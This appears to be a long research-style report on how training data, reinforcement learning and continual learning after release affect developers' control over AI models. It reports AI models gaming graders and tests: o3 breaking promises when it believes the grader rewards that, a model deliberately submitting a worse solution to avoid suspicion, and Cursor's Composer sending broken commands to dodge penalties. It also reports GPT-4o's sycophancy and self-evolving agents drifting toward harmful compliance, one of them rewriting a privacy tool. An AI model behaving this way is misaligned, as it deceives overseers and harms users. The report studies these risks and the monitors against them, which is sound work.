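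The EU's required summaries do not close this gap. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its form as a "common minimal baseline" of public information, starting with the developer, the model, and the types and overall size of the data. *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the summary as a way to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. The summary can help a publisher work out whether a company used its articles, but it contains none of the training data, so nobody could use it to scan for patterns, trace an answer or calculate a persona score.

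Regulators may be able to learn more. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A regulator could ask a company for samples of its data and the results of the company's own checks. A search tool like OLMoTrace could let inspectors query a corpus without taking a copy.

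Synthetic data makes outside oversight harder. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, point out that some proposals for regulating AI rely on watching data move between those who produce it, process it and train on it. With synthetic data, one company may do all three, leaving no transfers for outsiders to watch. Outsiders also can't look up a synthetic document at a public address, as they can a web page, so they have to rely on whatever record the company kept.

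Because of subliminal learning, that record may need to cover how the model that wrote the document was trained, as well as the model's name and instructions. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to have a preference using synthetic documents, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. Teachers that saw the preference at the start of each document became about as biased as those that saw it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias to their students. Testing the teachers' behaviour would not have revealed this difference. If the teacher belongs to another company, as with many of K2's demonstrations, the developer may have no access to its training records.

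A model can also inherit what an earlier model learned without being trained on the same data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers started with part of the weights of the model's predecessor, Solar Open 1, then trained the new model on about 12 trillion tokens. A complete list of those tokens would leave out the data used to train Solar Open 1.

### Would a smaller dataset be easier to inspect?

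A smaller dataset is easier to read, but reading it may not reveal what a model will learn from it. A team could go through 10,000 examples in a few weeks, and a company that needed so few could afford the careful review described earlier. But the DeepMind team could have read all its clarification examples without finding a bad one, and nobody could find the love of cats by reading 10,000 lists of numbers. When the teacher supplied probabilities, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the usual transfer from a few hundred different texts, each used many times.

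It is also unclear how much a smaller dataset helps people trace a model's behavior back to its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence functions were much better at finding sentences with reflexive words when the model had trained on less text, but the amount of text made only a modest difference for the other three grammatical patterns.

The main advantage of a small dataset may be that developers can experiment with it. They can remove a suspicious group of examples, retrain the model and see what changes, as the DeepMind team did with its validating openings. A company can't retrain a model on 10 trillion tokens to check every suspicion. Developers can also use MAGIC on a small dataset, but it takes too much computation to use on a pretraining corpus. With these methods they can find out how the data affect the model, even when reading the examples gives them the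 wrong idea or no idea.

Developers can already repeat fine-tuning on a small dataset to check their guesses about its effects, but the results apply only to the model they test. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 lists of numbers may give one model a favourite animal and leave another unchanged, because the effect depends on each model's earlier training. As long as that earlier training takes trillions of tokens, the fine-tuning dataset is only a small part of what people would need to inspect. A system that learned everything from a small dataset would remove this problem because its developers could repeat all of its training, though they would still have to know which behaviour to test for.

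## Are AI systems coming to need less data, and what would that change?

Companies still train their largest models on about as much text as they can get. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The largest now contain tens of trillions of tokens. Recent growth has probably been slower. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and doubling every six months from there would have reached more than 1,000 trillion by 2026, over 30 times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4.

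In small experiments, researchers have considerably reduced the amount of text a model needs to reach a given level of ability. As Tucker and colleagues described, a company could use such gains to train on less text or to build a more capable model with the same text. The growth of the largest datasets suggests that companies have mostly chosen greater capability.

### Why a larger model still needs data

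The best-known scaling law for pretraining comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 to see how size and data affect error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model being too small, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra error from having too little text, and it shrinks as the corpus grows. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments.

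Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Making the model larger reduces only the 0.083 term. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.85. It would need about 320 billion tokens to match the model with 70 billion weights, so unlimited size would reduce the need for data by a factor of 4.4. Later researchers have revised the constants, which changes this factor, but the data term remains no matter how large the model is.

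To save much more data, researchers have to reduce B or raise β, and both depend on the learning method and the quality of the text. If a new method learned as much from one token as the old one did from ten, B would fall by nearly half. The law describes training from scratch, not fine-tuning.

### Learning more from the same text

The simplest way to use less data is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text. Further passes quickly became less useful, partly because a model that keeps training on the same documents starts to memorise them.

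*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes ways to continue past this point. One is much stronger regularisation, here a penalty that keeps the model's weights small and makes memorising harder. Another is ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions so that some of their mistakes cancel out. In experiments with 200 million tokens of text, the researchers estimated that combining these methods with larger models could match the usual method with about a fifth of the data. They then trained a single model an eighth the size of the ensemble to imitate it, which kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

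The research company Q Labs has since reported a larger gain. In its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest to learn as much as possible from a small corpus, ten 1.8-billion-weight models trained on 100 million tokens together matched what a standard model normally needs a billion tokens to achieve. A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, which is within the amount of language a child needs. But a standard model trained on a billion tokens is still very weak, and a tenfold gain closes only a small part of a gap of a thousandfold or more.

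Similar methods work on scientific data. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, used one recipe for repeated training on molecules, DNA and crystal structures. A single training run matched ordinary models that had up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. This could affect efforts to keep knowledge of viruses out of biological models, such as the protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, because a model might learn much more from the few viral sequences that a filter missed.

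Needing less data is different from computing becoming cheaper. If the price of chips halves, a company can train on the same text for less money, but its control over the text does not change. The methods above use more computing in order to use less text. One pass of Q Labs' ensemble over its small corpus takes as much computing as one pass of a single 1.8-billion-weight model over a corpus ten times the size, and repeated passes multiply that amount. Q Labs considers this worthwhile because the supply of computing is growing much faster than the supply of text.

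Investors seem to agree that data efficiency is worth pursuing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power had raised $1 billion by October 2026, at a valuation four times that of January. This funding doesn't show that the methods work for large models. The experiments on text used less than a hundred-thousandth as much text as DeepSeek did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* predicts that its gains would persist with more data, but this is an extrapolation.

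### What a faster learner does to a filter

If the gains did carry over to large models, they would make dangerous knowledge harder to filter out. Suppose a corpus contains a billion tokens of hazardous material, and a model needs 100 million of them to learn the subject. A filter must catch at least 90% of the material to prevent this. If a model is 100 times as efficient, it needs only a million tokens, and the filter must catch 99.9%. In general,

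share the filter must catch = 1 − (tokens needed to learn the subject ÷ hazardous tokens in the corpus)

If the company instead cuts its corpus in proportion to the gain in efficiency, the amount of hazardous material falls too, and the filter still needs to catch only 90% of it.

| Efficiency of the learner | Tokens needed | About how many books | Filter must catch, same corpus | Filter must catch, corpus cut in proportion |
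|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 million | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 times | 10 million | 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 times | 1 million | 10 | 99.9% | 90% |

A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous material leaves 50 million tokens, so it would fail if a model learned just twice as efficiently as today's. Catching 99.9% would probably mean removing much more ordinary science. But with a much smaller corpus, a company could afford a better filter. For example, the most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tested would cost a hundredth as much to run on a hundredth as much text.

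Shrinking the corpus doesn't stop people from retraining a model after release. They would need about ten books instead of a thousand, whatever the company did with its own data. The methods for saving data may help them directly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the amount of mathematical text needed to improve an already pretrained model fell by a factor of 17.5 with the same approach. An attacker restoring a missing subject does something close to this. If the saving were the same in biology, the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's team used against their filtered models would shrink to about 17 million.

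Real learning has no sharp threshold like the one in this example, and some documents affect a model far more than others. The example also assumes that a model trains on each document once. If a developer gains efficiency by making dozens of passes over the corpus, the model trains dozens of times on every document that the filter missed.

### Learning from attempts instead of text

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, because the model generates its own training data. One pass through K2's office tasks produced about 179,000 attempts. Nobody could filter these before the model made them. Software can discard bad attempts as they appear, but in practice that filter is another part of the scoring rule.

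*Beam Model Technical Report* borrows from population genetics to predict what a model will learn from reinforcement learning. The prediction depends on how often a behaviour appears before that training and how much better or worse than average the attempts containing it score. For example, if 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and they score slightly higher, so that each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.05, half the answers will be flattering after about 45 rounds. If only one answer in a million was flattering at the start, reaching half would take about 280 rounds. If none were, flattery could not spread, because there would be no flattering answers to reward.

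The Beam team estimated the speed of learning from a single training run, then used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same approach predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward rules, using only measurements taken before training. This is promising for oversight because a developer could sample a model's attempts, score them and change the reward before misbehaviour spread.

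A habit can spread even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average level = covariance between the trait and how much training favours each attempt

The covariance is positive if training tends to favour attempts with the trait. In one simulation, researchers rewarded only the quality of an action and gave some actions an irrelevant trait. They kept the reward rule the same and varied the correlation between the trait and quality. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. For example, a model could become more confident in general if its most confident answers also tended to be its most accurate, even though its developers rewarded only accuracy.

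Earlier training data still matter in reinforcement learning because they determine which behaviours a model tries. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning strengthens habits that are already common. This gives developers another reason to teach good values early, although experiments have produced conflicting results on whether those values survive reinforcement learning.

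Training a model on more varied tasks can favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants and supplying it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundred kinds of task, each with its own best method. A habit that helps with only one kind earns rewards in about 1% of the training, while the general habit could earn rewards in all of it. In a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that the general habit can prevail over the specialized ones even if it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are varied enough. Multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold reduction in the habit's starting frequency.

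*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates the usual advice to train on a wider range of situations. Variety discourages narrow shortcuts, but it doesn't by itself favour honesty over pleasing the grader, because both are useful in many situations. The scoring rule has to favour honesty where the two conflict.

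### Learning to please the grader

A model that learns what its grader rewards may behave perfectly for as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell such a model from one that shares the developers' aims, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents implying that the grader rewarded one thing, and a second copy on matching documents implying the opposite. Any difference in how the two copies then behaved showed how much the model's behaviour depended on pleasing the grader. If the team had instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

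The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
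|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. A developer who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that reinforcement learning had improved its values.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with morally neutral habits. For example, they taught models that users preferred one way of writing a loop in code and the grader preferred another. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 favoured the grader's style more than earlier versions did. The results changed much less during the run when the documents described a disagreement between two authorities that were not graders, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so reinforcement learning had apparently not just made the model more obedient to everybody.

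A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its coding tests shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points towards whatever it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 points for the original model. Models from other companies also show signs of this sort of reasoning. The paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model obtaining the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitting a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

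It is not yet clear how common the effect is. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they may differ a good deal from models that companies release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the result in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This may be because o3 went through far more reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

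If a model learns to please its grader, more data may not correct it. If it predicts the grader accurately, it behaves differently from an honest model only when the grader is mistaken, and in those cases training rewards the model that pleases the grader. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model what the grader wants in that setting.

The same method could help explain why rewarding beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, improved an OpenAI model's behaviour. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that graders no longer reward truthfulness, then check whether it remains truthful. This would help them find out how much of the improvement depended on pleasing a grader.

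### Learners that do not imitate people

So far, reinforcement learning has mostly adjusted models that already imitate human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that the most capable future systems will learn more like brains do, without imitating human writing first. He expects them to plan and act based on rewards from the start, and thinks their safety problems will be closer to those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, than to those of language models.

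Byrnes's argument depends on the odd way that pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. When a language model encounters the letter "a" in its training text, it becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place. People learn differently. Someone who sees a stranger queue for ice cream learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. People do copy one another a great deal, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, such as a wish to fit in. A learner without those drives could understand people very well and still exploit them.

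Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that would last, kindness that would give way to betrayal when an opportunity arose, and everything else, including incoherence and bad temper. If the shares are 60%, 5% and 35%, training on human approval removes most of the last group but cannot distinguish the two kinds of kindness, because they look the same to a rater. Their shares grow to about 92% and 8%, so lasting kindness is still twelve times as common. Byrnes says this favourable ratio comes entirely from human text, so a brain-like learner would not start with it. He expects reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to make the ratio worse by rewarding success however the model achieves it.

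Its developers would have to produce good motives through the reward function, the part of the program that calculates rewards. Byrnes says nobody knows what to write there. If the function rewards only observable behaviour, it gives the same reward for avoiding bad actions as for avoiding getting caught. He has some hope, because human brains develop compassion, and he guesses that the genes responsible amount to some dozens or hundreds of lines of code. If he is right, developers would have to use a short piece of code to instil much of what they now instil with trillions of tokens.

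Developers could instead train a classifier on human judgements of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward function, much as they now do for language models. Byrnes replies that this works today because the training only slightly adjusts a model that can already do most of what people want. Language models trained too heavily to score well on such a classifier tend to produce nonsense. A learner that got all its abilities from rewards would need heavy training on them to learn anything, and Byrnes expects it to become competent but have strange aims.

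Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagrees about how much would be lost. He expects many current methods to transfer to systems like MuZero, including training on human feedback, tools for examining a model's internals, and measures for containing untrusted models. He also expects a gradual transition, with developers building language models into the new systems. In that case, some human-like behaviour might remain, and weaker versions of the new systems would appear first, giving researchers time to study them. He accepts that the two kinds of system can differ greatly in how hard they are to align.

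Experiments on current models suggest that human text is a less reliable source of good behaviour than Byrnes's division implies. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on an ordinary corpus had only a slight preference for good behaviour, though the model was small and the questions concerned AIs in unusual situations. But the o3 results fit Byrnes's prediction that heavy reinforcement learning makes bad motives more likely, at least when it is not combined with safety training.

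Byrnes worries more about AI systems no longer imitating humans than about how much data they need. Q Labs' ensemble learned from about as much language as a child does, but it did so by predicting human text, so it kept the feature that Byrnes considers protective. MuZero imitated nobody, yet it needed an enormous number of games. A learner's data efficiency therefore doesn't determine how human-like it is. However, imitation might be lost along with a large gain in efficiency if researchers achieve that gain by copying the brain.

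### Which gains would weaken control

Some gains in data efficiency come from better training material. If Millidge is right that carefully ordered synthetic lessons will teach models faster, the benefit goes to whoever has those lessons. A model that learns quickly from them may still learn slowly from a badly written document that got past a filter. Such gains strengthen a developer's control, although attackers may eventually use AI to write good lessons too.

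Anyone who can train the model can use repeated passes, stronger regularisation and ensembling. A company that keeps its weights private can use these methods to train on less text and check that text more carefully. Once a company publishes the weights, others can use the same methods to restore what the company left out.

A developer's control through data would weaken most if the model learned more from every example, whoever supplied it. Such a model might learn a dangerous subject from a few documents the developer failed to filter out, or a bad habit from a few badly scored attempts. Control would weaken further if the model kept learning after release from material its developer had never seen. The developer's corrections would also work faster, but they would help only after someone noticed the problem.

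In reinforcement learning, developers control what a model learns through the tasks and the scoring rule rather than the text. A person can read a scoring rule in an afternoon, but not a pretraining corpus. The rule's effects depend on what the model tries, though the Beam team's predictions suggest that developers can measure part of this before training begins.

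## What happens when systems keep learning after release?

Most models stop learning before release, so people use the same model that the testers examined. A system with continual learning keeps changing after release, and its developer may never see much of what it learns from.

### Three levels of continual learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three levels of continual learning by where a system keeps what it has learned. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that her team writes dates with the year first. At the first level, the assistant keeps this information in its context window and loses it when the session ends. At the second, it writes the information to a file that it reads in later sessions. At the third, the information changes the model's weights.

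The first two levels are already in wide use. Many assistants remember facts about a user between conversations, and agents can save instructions for tasks they expect to do again. Changing the weights after release is still mostly a research subject. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) observed that no company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does. That still seems to be true a year later.

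Some coding tools come close to learning continuously after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to it. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, but Composer doesn't change during a conversation, and the company tests each version before releasing it.

Mistakes are much easier to correct at the second level than at the third. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that people can delete a harmful document from a system's store, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one lesson from its weights. The weights also hold the model's safety training. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things, so a model that learns a lot after release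 could gradually lose that training.

### When developers no longer choose the lessons

The first concern in a 2026 series of forum essays on continual learning and alignment is that developers would no longer choose the data a system learns from. During post-training, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. A system that learns on the job in effect goes through another stage of training, in which it succeeds by doing well at whatever work its users give it. The essays compare this with how jobs change people. Professionals who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Emergent misalignment makes the results harder to predict, since a narrow lesson can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

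An agent might also revise its own aims. To do difficult, open-ended work, it has to ask whether its smaller goals are worth pursuing, and according to the essays it will probably sometimes question its main goals too. This might happen when two goals conflict, or when it learns something that changes how it understands the world. It could then replace a collection of values with one simpler principle that seems to explain them, much as a person with ordinary moral beliefs might become a utilitarian. The new principle could be an improvement, such as wider concern for animals, or a disaster, such as a wish to end all suffering by killing everyone. A model without lasting memory loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but a continual learner could keep it and act on it later.

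Values might then spread from one copy of a system to another. Copies that learn on the job would be more useful if they shared a memory or weight updates. According to the essays, a desire for influence would be especially likely to spread this way, because an agent that has this desire also has a reason to pass it on. Some chatbots with a particular personality have already persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate that personality in other conversations. With a shared memory, they would not need users to do this.

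These effects could build on each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit from a task with poorly designed rewards, turn it into a general aim while reflecting, and pass that aim on to thousands of copies. The first step has the most evidence, since models in many experiments have learned things their developers didn't intend. The later steps rest mainly on argument. An agent might reflect only on its methods, or its original values might be good enough for reflection to do no harm. The essays take both objections seriously and suggest an experiment in which researchers give a model conflicting goals, let it reflect on the conflict, train it on its own conclusions and see how its goals change.

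Developers now have the advantage of training a system last, by doing their safety training at the end. The final concern is that this advantage passes to users if the system keeps learning after release.

### Studying what a filter removed

Continual learning could also make data filtering less useful. A model trained on filtered data can already use the removed information if someone puts it in the prompt, but it can take in only so much in one session and starts over in the next. The essays argue that a continual learner could study the removed material over many sessions and remember it.

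In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on about 300 million tokens restored only part of what the filter had removed. An agent reading a million tokens a day would need ten months to read that much, but a thousand copies that pooled what they learned would need only about seven hours. It is unknown whether they would learn as much from reading on the job as from ordinary training, but gains in sample efficiency would reduce the amount they had to read.

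A company could also filter what a system learns after release. This would be harder than screening a customer's dataset before fine-tuning, when software can examine all the examples together, because an attacker could give the system hazardous material one piece at a time, mixed with ordinary work. If the system stores what it learns as text, the company can at least check those notes as well as the material the system read.

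The essays expect filtering to remain useful for shaping a model's dispositions early in training, though experiments on that use have had mixed results.

### Learning from users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

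The checks before release didn't stop the update. The new version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

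Although this was an ordinary update that people at OpenAI decided to release, it is some of the best evidence about learning from users, because it involved a real product with a very large number of them. The people who rated answers and the people who tried the new version could make the same mistake, so the trial was a poor check on the training. A system that learned automatically from the same ratings would have lacked even the expert testers, whom OpenAI ignored. However, OpenAI fixed the problem within days because it could return to a single earlier version. If every user had a separately trained model, going back would also erase the useful things each model had learned.

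Cursor uses feedback from users much more often. For each new version of Composer, it converts billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent a broken tool command, so the model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

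Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt at cheating works like a bug report. This is a good argument about an assistant that stops editing code, because programmers want their code edited and soon notice when it isn't. It is much weaker for faults that users enjoy or can't see. GPT-4o's flattery got good ratings, and a programmer might be happy with code that contains a hidden security flaw.

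### Agents that learn from their own notes

A stored memory can make an agent less safe even if its weights never change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, and save short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests along with the three most relevant lessons. All seven models became more likely to comply.

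A control experiment replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length to check that longer prompts weren't responsible. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests in the browser tests.

| Model | Before learning | With lessons from harmless tasks | With a longer prompt but no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
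| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons covered how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them. For example, a lesson on lighting something in the kitchen is harmless in ordinary use but becomes dangerous when someone asks the agent to start a fire. Giving an agent more of these lessons at once made it less safe. In a minority of cases, the lessons only helped the agent format its answer correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed. That part of the increase in harmful behavior reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm.

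In the household tests, safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and no model recovered. When Zhao and colleagues continued some runs beyond 800 steps, safety declined further. Agents that also remembered refusing harmful tasks behaved more safely, but they refused harmless requests more often.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent. After three rounds of learning strategies from software tasks, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. The share of these requests that succeeded, for example by producing working harmful code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

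They also gave agents records of past actions and their ratings. The agents often copied whatever had been rated highly. A customer service agent offered refunds to people who hadn't asked for one, and a medical agent told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models made choices like these in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the 40 cases to tempt the agents, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

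*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could learn with otherwise identical agents that could not. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Some of the learning agents could revise their standing instructions, some their handling of memory, and others their tools. Software repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find cases in which learning led to a safety failure, such as sending private information to the wrong person. In the 720 tests the software selected, the learning agents failed 316 times and the fixed agents never failed.

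The zero comes from how the software selected the tests. Across all 3,435 tasks it tried, the learning agents failed 32% of the time and the fixed agents 24%. Even this gap may be larger than it would be in normal use, because the software was rewriting tasks to make the learning agents fail. The learning agents were also more useful, completing 47% of the selected tasks compared with 36% for the fixed ones. Agents that could revise their tools failed most often. One rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request.

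### Small losses that add up

Harmless training that changes a model's weights can also weaken its safety. Shao and colleagues tracked models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. The models' scores on a safety test drifted downwards over 200 steps. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary instructions. Safety barely changed after a little of this training, fell most with a moderate amount, and then levelled off.

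*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns about losses too small for anyone to notice at each step. If every new version is 1% less likely to comply with safety rules than the one before, then after 50 versions the compliance rate is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

of what it was at the start, a fall of about 40%. At a new version every five hours, this would take a little over ten days. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would see a 1% change every time and might dismiss it as noise. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the whole loss.

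The constant 1% is only an illustration. In several of the experiments, safety levelled off instead of declining steadily. It can still level off at an unacceptable level, as it did for agents that were carrying out half or more of the harmful requests.

### Testing a system that changes

Safety tests become less informative as a system changes after testing. The Oxford Martin article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. It gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. Users who object to its refusals usually have good reasons, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognize safety tests and behave more carefully during them.

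Retesting at intervals would help, but the system might learn from the tests unless testers switch learning off first, as Das and colleagues did. The number of systems is a harder problem. If 100 million users each have their own version, nobody can test them all. Testers who checked 300 randomly chosen versions and found nothing wrong could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were faulty, but there might still be nearly a million faulty versions.

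Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at one moment. Before release, testers would put it through long series of realistic interactions, pausing regularly to measure its abilities and behaviour. They could use the results to train a second model that predicts how a particular copy of the system will develop. A company could then pause or reverse the learning before a predicted behaviour appeared.

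Such predictions could fail if small differences in what copies experience grow until the copies behave quite differently, as small errors ruin a long-range weather forecast. They could also fail if a system has several stable patterns of behaviour and the tests lead it into only some of them. One example is enough to prove that a system has either problem, but no number of successful tests can rule both out. According to the forum essays, months of real work are also hard to imitate in a laboratory, because what an agent remembers from one week affects what it does and learns in the next.

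Testers might instead look inside the model. If researchers knew which parts of a network produced refusals, software could check after every update whether those parts still worked. The parts might deteriorate before the behaviour changed, which could give testers an early warning. But current methods describe a network at a single moment, and researchers have no mature way to track its parts as it learns.

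### When does a changed model count as new?

Laws about AI models often treat them as finished products. As Wilf-Townsend explains, some provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of what they can do. A model that gained dangerous abilities in use might need stricter rules than the computing power used in its original training would suggest, and an audit done before release would no longer describe it accurately.

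If every update counted as a new model, a system that learned from each conversation would need endless approvals. Counting interactions doesn't give a natural boundary either, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has no principled answer to whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or ten million. It suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators approved, and re-evaluating it whenever it goes further. Developers would also keep detailed records of what the model had learned, so that investigators could find out how it had changed.

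A limit like this is more sensible than one based on the number of updates, because it depends on what the model does. But someone has to choose what to measure. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's standard tests, so a limit based on those tests might not have triggered a new evaluation.

It is also unclear who should be responsible for the changes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose use of it unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The developer knows the most about how to prevent this change but no longer controls what the model learns, and the agent who caused it knows the least. Regulators might monitor each customer's version, which could expose a lot of private information, or restrict the kinds of learning that developers may allow.

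### Keeping control of what a system learns

Continual learning also gives people new ways to supervise a system. If the system keeps its memories as readable text, people can see what it has learned, correct false beliefs and delete bad habits, which nobody can do with lessons from pretraining. A fuller record of its past actions could also help an honest agent explain them. The forum essays recommend keeping as much learning as possible in text that people can edit, and keeping the lessons that matter most for safety there even if others go into the weights.

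As with training data, a person can read every one of a system's memories and still miss a problem with the set as a whole. Each note in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues was harmless, and a reviewer checking them one by one would probably have approved them all. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have had to notice that hardly any of the notes mentioned refusing.

Watching how an agent uses its memories can be more effective. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read an agent's written reasoning before the agent acted. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools. An agent can reason well and still use a tool with flawed code, so people would need to inspect the tools separately.

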